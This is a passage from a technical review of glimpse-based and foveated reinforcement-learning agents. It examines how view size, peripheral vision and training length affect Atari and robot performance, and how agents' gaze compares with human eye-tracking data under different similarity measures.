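The researchers also picked the best glimpse sizes using the same test scores that they then compared with the baselines. Picking the highest of several noisy averages tends to overstate how good a setting is. For example, if two settings were equally good and each average had a standard error of 60 points, the higher one would exceed the true score by about 34 points on average. That is more than the 19-point gap between the glimpse agent and the LSTM baseline in CarRacing. In Pong the effect is negligible because the chosen setting beat the other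 glimpse sizes tested with three patches by more than 30 points.

A fairer procedure would choose the size from one set of runs and report the score from new ones. It would also need more than three runs. Querido and colleagues found that their agent varied more between runs than the full-frame agents in all three games, and they leave the reason for future work.

### SUGARL's windows and training time

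SUGARL provides a broader comparison, across 26 Atari games. Besides the main tests at one million steps, Shang and Ryoo trained some agents for five million. None of the agents in the table had a peripheral view, and every score is relative to a full-frame DQN after one million steps:

| Window | 1 million steps | 5 million steps | Share of full-frame score at 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 0.475 | 1.170 | 28% |
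| 30×30 | 0.810 | 1.121 | 27% |
| 50×50 | 0.805 | 1.553 | 38% |
| Full frame | 1 | 4.106 | 100% |

After one million training steps, enlarging the window from 30 to 50 pixels made no difference to the score. After five million, the 50-pixel window scored clearly higher, and the 20-pixel window had caught up with the 30-pixel one. The best window size therefore depends on how long the agent trains, so comparing sizes at a single training length can be misleading.

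The gap between partial and full views also widened. Between one and five million steps, the agent's score almost doubled with a 50×50 window but quadrupled with the full frame. Shang and Ryoo explain that limited vision slows learning. The partial-view agents showed no sign of catching up by five million steps, though they eventually would if slower learning were the only problem.

SUGARL's advantage over simpler training also shrank with more steps. With a 50×50 window, the agent that used a single policy for both joystick and window, and no added penalty, scored 0.171 after one million steps, about a fifth of SUGARL's score. After five million, it scored 1.145, about three-quarters of SUGARL's.

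The type of memory changed how much the agent gained from a larger window. Going from 20×20 to 50×50 raised the score from 0.475 to about 0.81 with the stitched memory, but only from 0.397 to 0.470 with an LSTM. An LSTM has to learn how views from different places fit together, whereas the stitched memory fits them together automatically. The Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic uses LSTMs, and its action network does not receive the gaze location, which may be another reason it needed such a wide view.

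For still images, extra looks can partly replace a larger view. On three of four tests, FoAViS kept improving when Hassler and colleagues allowed it more than the four looks it had trained with. On the fourth, a search for a digit among letters, it had little room to improve. An agent playing a game has less opportunity to make up for a small view with extra looks, because the scene changes between them.

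### A small peripheral view makes a large difference

SUGARL has an optional peripheral view with a resolution of only 20×20. Shang and Ryoo found that an agent with this view beat the full-frame DQN's overall score by 0.01 to 0.2 after one million steps. Even the best window size scored almost 0.2 below the DQN without the view. Adding the view's 400 values to a 20×20 window more than doubled the score, a larger gain than the agent got from enlarging the window to 50×50, which added 2,100 pixels.

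With a 50×50 window and the peripheral view, SUGARL beat the full-frame agent in 13 of 26 games. Shang and Ryoo interpret this as a sign that choosing what to look at filters out distractions. But winning half the games is weak support for a general advantage, and SUGARL also received the penalty for losing track of its own actions, while the full-frame DQN learned from the game score alone. Training a full-frame agent with the same penalty would help separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the view.

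At five million steps, the full-frame agent leads the agents without a peripheral view by a wide margin. It is unclear from this comparison whether the version with a peripheral view would also have fallen behind.

These results make the agent's gaze harder to interpret. The published SUGARL heatmaps come from agents without a peripheral view. Adding a peripheral view raised scores considerably, but a heatmap of those agents' windows would be less complete because it would leave out what they saw in the periphery.

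Göransson (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Active Vision on Atari Environments*, compared wide, blurred views with narrow, sharp ones more directly. The later paper by Göransson and Krueger gives details for seven Breakout agents, which learned from 80×80 frames:

| View | Values per frame | Result in Breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 6,400 | Learned fastest at the start |
| 50×50, full resolution | 2,500 | Reached high scores |
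| 50×50, half resolution | 625 | Worse than at full resolution |
| 70×70, half resolution | 1,225 | Faster and better than 50×50 at full resolution |
| 70×70, sharp centre, blurred edges | 1,450 | About the same as 70×70 at half resolution |
| 70×70, half resolution, with periphery | Up to 1,241 | Faster than without periphery |
| 70×70, sharp centre, blurred edges, with periphery | Up to 1,466 | Faster than without periphery |

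The 70×70 view at half resolution had about half as many values as the sharp 50×50 view but produced better results. The view with a sharp centre used full resolution for the inner 30×30 pixels, half resolution out to 50×50 and quarter resolution out to 70×70. It also outperformed the sharp 50×50 view, although it showed less detail between 30 and 50 pixels, so the extra width must have outweighed that loss. Göransson and Krueger attribute the improvement to the blurred outer ring, which they describe as the only addition.

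The periphery was a 5×5-pixel picture of the whole screen, with at most 16 pixels outside the main view. These pixels noticeably sped up learning. The agents looked mostly at the lower half of the screen, where the paddle is, and Göransson and Krueger suggest that the periphery showed them roughly where the remaining bricks were. If so, the agents got useful information from an area that would be dark on a heatmap.

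The gaze of Göransson and Krueger's agent hardly moved. They attribute this to the size of the view, since a 70×70 area already covers 77% of the frame. The outermost patch in Querido and colleagues' Pong agent covers almost the same share, and that agent's gaze also stayed near one place. Göransson and Krueger add that an agent with only a low-resolution image and no gaze control did much worse, so the periphery did not replace the main view.

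These comparisons are limited because the paper reports only seven trained models in Breakout and shows their scores as learning curves, without a measure of how much repeated runs would differ. But Göransson also concluded from the wider set of Atari experiments in the thesis that the size of the view mattered more than its resolution and that the periphery generally helped.

Robots need fine detail more often than Atari agents do, so the balance can be different. *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested a network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. Keeping the image sharp around the predicted gaze point and reducing detail elsewhere lowered the success rate from 85.9% to 78.5%. The paper suggests this happened because the arm needed details of the table and surrounding objects to judge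 positions.

That test removed detail without adding anything to make up for it. Kerr and colleagues instead kept the number of input pixels the same. One version of their robot received four 224×224 views at different scales, sharpest at the centre, and another received a single 448×448 image at uniform resolution. When the target was an emergency-stop button, the version with a sharp centre had an average error of 4.0 cm in the slow test and 4.7 cm in the fast test, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 cm for the uniform version.

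The robot with the sharp centre kept the button near the middle of its view, while the one with uniform resolution only kept it somewhere in view. When a person placed a yellow cup in the scene, the uniform-resolution robot divided its attention between the cup and the button, and slowly moving the cup could make the robot lose the button. With uniform resolution, a robot gains little by centring its target, so its gaze location shows less precisely what it is following.

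## Do agents look where human players look?

Querido and colleagues compared where their Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic agent looked with where they would look when playing the same games. In Space Invaders, they thought the agent's gaze was close to a human's because it stayed on the lower rows of enemies. In Pong, the agent looked near the middle of the screen, whereas they expected a person to watch the ball and their own paddle. In CarRacing, they could not explain the agent's gaze. They did not record human eye movements, and they say a better comparison would need a more systematic method, such as an eye tracker.

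Comparisons between agents' attention and human gaze assume that skilled players look at what matters in a game, so an agent that looks in the same places is probably using the same information. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to measure this similarity in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*. They added soft attention to full-frame agents on six Atari games and scored the attention maps against recordings of human gaze. They describe the match as close, but mainly stress that it is clearly better than chance.

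Similarity to human gaze can give limited support to an interpretation of an agent's heatmap. If people playing Space Invaders watch the lower rows of enemies, the agent's gaze there is less likely to be an accident of training. But to conclude that the agent uses those enemies as a person would, one would also have to show that both people and the agent use what they look at.

### Recordings of human players

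Much of the research on human gaze in Atari games uses the recordings in *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019). Four amateurs played 20 games for a total of 117 hours while an eye tracker measured their gaze 1,000 times a second. The tracker's average error was 0.4 degrees of visual angle, on a screen about 45 degrees wide. The games include Space Invaders but not Pong or CarRacing, so researchers could use these recordings to check only one of the three judgements that Querido and colleagues made.

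The game stopped at every frame until the player pressed a key. Holding a key down made it run at 20 frames a second, a third of its normal speed. At normal speed, people react 250 to 300 milliseconds late, so each recorded action responds to an earlier frame. Stopping the game avoided this problem and gave players time to look around. In a simple frame of Frostbite, a player looked at one place and acted after 217 milliseconds, while in a complicated frame, the player looked at several places and took 1,158 milliseconds. With this extra time, the players equalled or beat known world records in eight games.

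The recordings therefore differ both from ordinary play and from how the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic plays. A person could look at several places before making a move, while the agent gets one glimpse per action and cannot stop the game, so even an agent with a human strategy would have to choose its glimpses differently.

### Measuring how alike two maps are

To make a human map, researchers usually replace each gaze point with a small bell curve and scale the total to 1. Let Q be the human map and P the agent's, with values Qᵢ and Pᵢ at pixel i. Three common measures are:

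| Measure | Definition | Perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation (CC) | Covariance of P and Q, divided by the product of their standard deviations | 1 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) | Σᵢ Qᵢ ln(Qᵢ / Pᵢ) | 0 |
| Area under the curve (AUC) | Probability that a place people looked at is brighter in P than a place they did not | 1 |

A fourth measure, normalized scanpath saliency, is the average brightness of the agent's map at the points where humans looked, measured in standard deviations above the map's mean.

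Suppose a screen has four equal cells, and a person divides their looks evenly between the first two. Agent A spreads its gaze widely, while agent B looks almost entirely at the first cell:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | CC | KL | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | | | |
| Agent A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Agent B | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

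Agent A's divergence, for example, is 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. By correlation, the two agents are about equally human-like. By KL, A is much closer to the person, because B nearly ignores a cell where the person spent half their time. By AUC, B is perfect, because the 0.02 it gives that cell is still more than the zero it gives the cells the person ignored. So a claim that an agent's gaze is human-like means little unless it names the measure.

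A bright centre can also produce a high score by itself. If two maps are round clouds in the middle of a large frame, with standard deviations a and b, their correlation is about 2ab/(a² + b²). Clouds with standard deviations of 30 and 15 pixels have a correlation of 0.8, even if one comes from a person following moving objects and the other from random noise around a fixed point. This could affect comparisons that use the published maps of the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic, which are densest near the middle. Nikulin and colleagues used shuffled AUC, a version of AUC that reduces the problem by comparing the places people looked at in one frame with places they looked at in other frames, so that a general preference for the centre doesn't raise the score.

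### Do agents become more human-like as they learn?

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, followed agents through training on six Atari games. These agents saw the full frame and had no gaze to record, so the researchers made saliency maps by blurring parts of the frame. The agents also often got into situations that expert players avoid, so the researchers trained a network on the Atari-HEAD recordings to predict where a person would look in any frame.

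The average correlation between the agents' maps and the predicted human maps rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 afterwards. Similarity also rose with the game score during training, with an average correlation of 0.813. That correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because any two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated. A comparison of finished agents, trained with several other algorithms, avoids this problem. Agents with more human-like maps again tended to score higher, with an average correlation of 0.631 across five games.

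Even after training, the agents resembled one another far more than they resembled people. Maps from agents that differed only in their random seeds had an average correlation of 0.924.

Guo and colleagues also examined 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention was less human-like in these frames than in normal play, which suggests that they missed a danger. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, it was more human-like than usual. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame, the agent attended to its character and the nearby ghost, much as a person would, but still ran into the ghost.

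The discount factor also affected how human-like the agents' attention was, with 0.9 giving the closest match. With 0.9999, agents playing Breakout attended mainly to the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. Guo and colleagues suggest that people keep such things in memory and check them only occasionally. The researchers therefore treat human gaze as a sign that something matters, but don't assume that what people overlook is unimportant. This is one reason they use KL, which mainly penalises an agent for missing places where people look.

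### What people use without looking at it

People can respond to things at the edge of their vision. *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (Krauss and Yairi, 2026) trained networks to predict each player's next action from the Atari-HEAD recordings, in order to estimate how much peripheral vision matters in Atari games. Some networks received the whole screen, while others received only the area within about 6 degrees of the player's gaze, roughly 9% of the screen.

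Removing everything outside that area reduced the networks' advantage over always guessing the most common action by a median of 35–44%. Removing the gaze maps, which showed the network where the player was looking, reduced it by only 2–3%.

The importance of the periphery varied from moment to moment. In about a third of situations, the area around the gaze was nearly enough to predict the player's action. In another group, just under a quarter of the total, the networks gave the player's actual action a probability of about 85% with the whole screen, but less than 40% without the periphery. A human gaze map is therefore sometimes a poor guide to the information people use.

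These figures measure what helps a network predict an action, which may differ from what the player used. For example, a player might look at an enemy, remember it and look away. The enemy would then be in the periphery when the player acted, so removing the periphery would hide it from the network. Krauss and Yairi acknowledge that this may inflate the importance of the periphery. But even a much smaller effect would mean people use information from places that are dark on their gaze maps.

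This casts doubt on the judgement about Pong. The Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic probably locates the paddles with its peripheral view, and a person might do the same. Guo and colleagues report that Atari-HEAD players rarely look directly at the character they control, so a Pong player may not watch their own paddle much either. Without human gaze recordings from Pong, we don't know whether the agent's gaze there is unlike a human's.

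### CR-Eyes: an agent with human limits

Lorenz and colleagues designed CR-Eyes to simulate how people look around while playing Atari games. It is based on computational rationality, the theory that people behave about as well as their physical and mental limits allow. If the theory is right, an agent with the same limits and goals as a person should learn to look in the same places. Researchers could then change one limit, such as memory, and predict how human gaze would change.

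CR-Eyes reads one patch of an 84×84 frame at a time, chosen from 25 positions on a 5×5 grid. It has no peripheral view, and its memory consists of the last four patches. EMMA, an existing model of eye movements, calculates how long each gaze shift takes. The agent can pause the game, as the people in Atari-HEAD could. Its reward is the game score minus penalties for pausing and for large eye movements.

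The training method is based on SUGARL. Lorenz and colleagues tuned the size of the penalties to match human data, so any agreement in how often the agent pauses or how far it moves its gaze is partly built in.

They tested the agent on three games:

| Game | CR-Eyes, normal play | CR-Eyes, pausing allowed | Non-expert person, normal play | Best 15-minute score in Atari-HEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
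| Asterix | 495 | 619 | 620 | 135,000 |
| Seaquest | 20 | 68 | 156 | 64,710 |
| H.E.R.O. | 5,112 | 8,649 | 6,087 | 77,185 |

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that CR-Eyes uses pauses to score higher, as people do, but pauses cannot explain the score increase in H.E.R.O., where the agent learned never to pause. In the other games, the agent and the human players both paused rarely, but the agent did so mostly just before losing, while people did so mainly in complicated situations.

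How closely the agent's gaze matches people's depends on which part of the game the maps cover. Over whole games of Seaquest, people looked mostly at the centre of the screen, while CR-Eyes looked mostly at the upper left, where its submarine starts. The two maps looked much more alike when the researchers cut the human recordings to the average length of the agent's games. Those games were short, so this comparison covers only the opening. A player who just looked at the submarine before it had moved far would produce a similar bright area.

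CR-Eyes did not look at things in the same sequence as human players. In one sequence from Asterix, the agent kept looking at an empty area at the middle right while its character was at the top left. It also regularly missed things that people consider relevant, such as approaching enemies. Lorenz and colleagues think people look ahead because they understand how the game will develop, whereas the agent has no model of the game for predicting events. They also suggest that the agent's lack of peripheral vision may change where it looks.

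These failures are only weak evidence against computational rationality. The theory concerns the best behaviour possible within certain limits, and CR-Eyes may be far from that. In Seaquest, CR-Eyes scored 68 after three million training steps, while a standard DQN that saw the full frame scored 5,286. Its gaze may differ from a person's because the researchers chose the wrong limits or because the agent had not yet learned to play. A better test would use an agent that has the same limits but plays Seaquest well.

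### Human-like patterns in still images

Two systems from 2026 allow more detailed comparisons with human eye movements, but both use still images, where the viewer's actions do not change what appears next.

Hassler and colleagues compared FoAViS with MIT1003, a set of recordings of people viewing photographs. They measured saccades, the quick jumps that the eye makes from one point to the next:

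| Property | People | FoAViS | Explanation that Hassler and colleagues suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of saccades | Mostly horizontal or vertical | Same, in models trained on photographs | Things of interest in photographs often line up this way |
| Reversals of direction | Common | Common | Gaze that reaches an edge has to turn back |
| Length of saccades | Shorter | Longer | Long saccades are slower and less accurate for people |
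| Short saccade after a long one | Common | No more than with random gaze | People may move to a new area and then explore it |
| Preference for the centre | Stronger | Weaker | None for the difference |

A model trained to find a digit among scattered letters had no preference for horizontal or vertical saccades. This supports the idea that such a preference comes from the content of photographs. In people, the effort of moving the eyes diagonally also contributes, so the same pattern can have partly different causes in a person and a model.

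FoAViS also developed a form of inhibition of return, the human tendency to avoid looking back at a place just seen. Hassler and colleagues let the models take ten looks at each photograph and tracked how strongly the location policy favoured each place. The preference for a place rose until the model looked there, then fell sharply and partly recovered. The reward did not explicitly encourage this, but each look was rewarded for improving the model's answer, and a second look at an unchanging place usually adds little.

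In Pong, the same habit could make the agent play worse, because the ball may return to a place the agent has just looked at. An agent that looked back immediately might play better, though it would seem less human by this measure.

The other system tests why people look where they do when they have no particular task. Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Look Where We Look*, propose that people are trying to understand the scene. They gave a vision-language model, which describes images in words, photographs that were sharp only around the gaze location. At an angle θ from that point, in degrees, the relative resolution was

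R = α / (α + θ)

With α set to 0.63, the model's descriptions were about as accurate as the ones people gave after two or four looks. At that setting, the image keeps about 11% of its resolution five degrees from the gaze location. A small network chose four further looks, and it earned a reward when a look brought the model's description closer to the one the model gave for the fully sharp image.

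The researchers compared this network, which they had not trained on human gaze, with 50 people who viewed 147 images for two seconds each. Both the network and the viewers often looked at people, text and objects important to the scene. The match was worse when the researchers trained the network to identify the smallest object or to classify the type of scene. It was also worse when the blur was much stronger (α = 0.2, or 4% resolution at five degrees) or much weaker (α = 20, or 80%).

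The system looked more at bodies and less at faces than people did. How well it matched human gaze overall depended on the measure. DeepGaze, a network trained on human gaze, predicted exact gaze locations better than the system did, with an AUC of 0.931 against 0.905 and a correlation of 0.628 against 0.372. But Murlidaran and colleagues found that their system matched people better than DeepGaze did in how often it looked at each kind of object.

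### When likeness misleads

An agent can attend to the same objects as a person and still play differently. The importance maps of Delfosse and colleagues' Pong agents highlighted the objects a person would probably name, but the agents could not play without seeing the opponent's paddle, whereas a person could have kept playing by watching the ball. In Space Invaders, the Glimpse-Based Actor-Critic's gaze appears human but may contribute little to its play, since an agent with random gaze scored about as well.

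An agent's gaze can also differ from a person's because its sensor differs. On the Atari-HEAD screen, the Pong agent's sharpest patch would be about 11 degrees wide and 5 degrees high, while people see fine detail only within a degree or two of where they look. The agent's outer patch also spans the full width of the court, so the agent has less need than a person to follow the ball. Experiments with blur support this explanation. Murlidaran and colleagues changed where their system looked by changing only how much it could see away from the centre.

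To separate the effect of the sensor from that of the strategy, people could play Pong through the agent's sensor. An eye tracker would follow their gaze while the display redrew the three patches around the point where they were looking. If their gaze also settled near the middle, the sensor would probably explain the agent's gaze. If they followed the ball, the agent's training or the way it combines views would be a more likely explanation.

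For Space Invaders, researchers could show the agent the recorded Atari-HEAD games, let it choose only where to look, and compare its gaze with each player's, frame by frame. The agreement between different players would give a realistic upper benchmark, and the agent's gaze locations in shuffled order would give a lower one. If the agent's gaze matched the players' no better in the real order than in the shuffled order, the likeness would come only from a shared preference for certain parts of the screen. If it matched much better, the agent would be looking at the same things as the players at the same times. Researchers could then move those things to find out whether the agent's actions depend on them.
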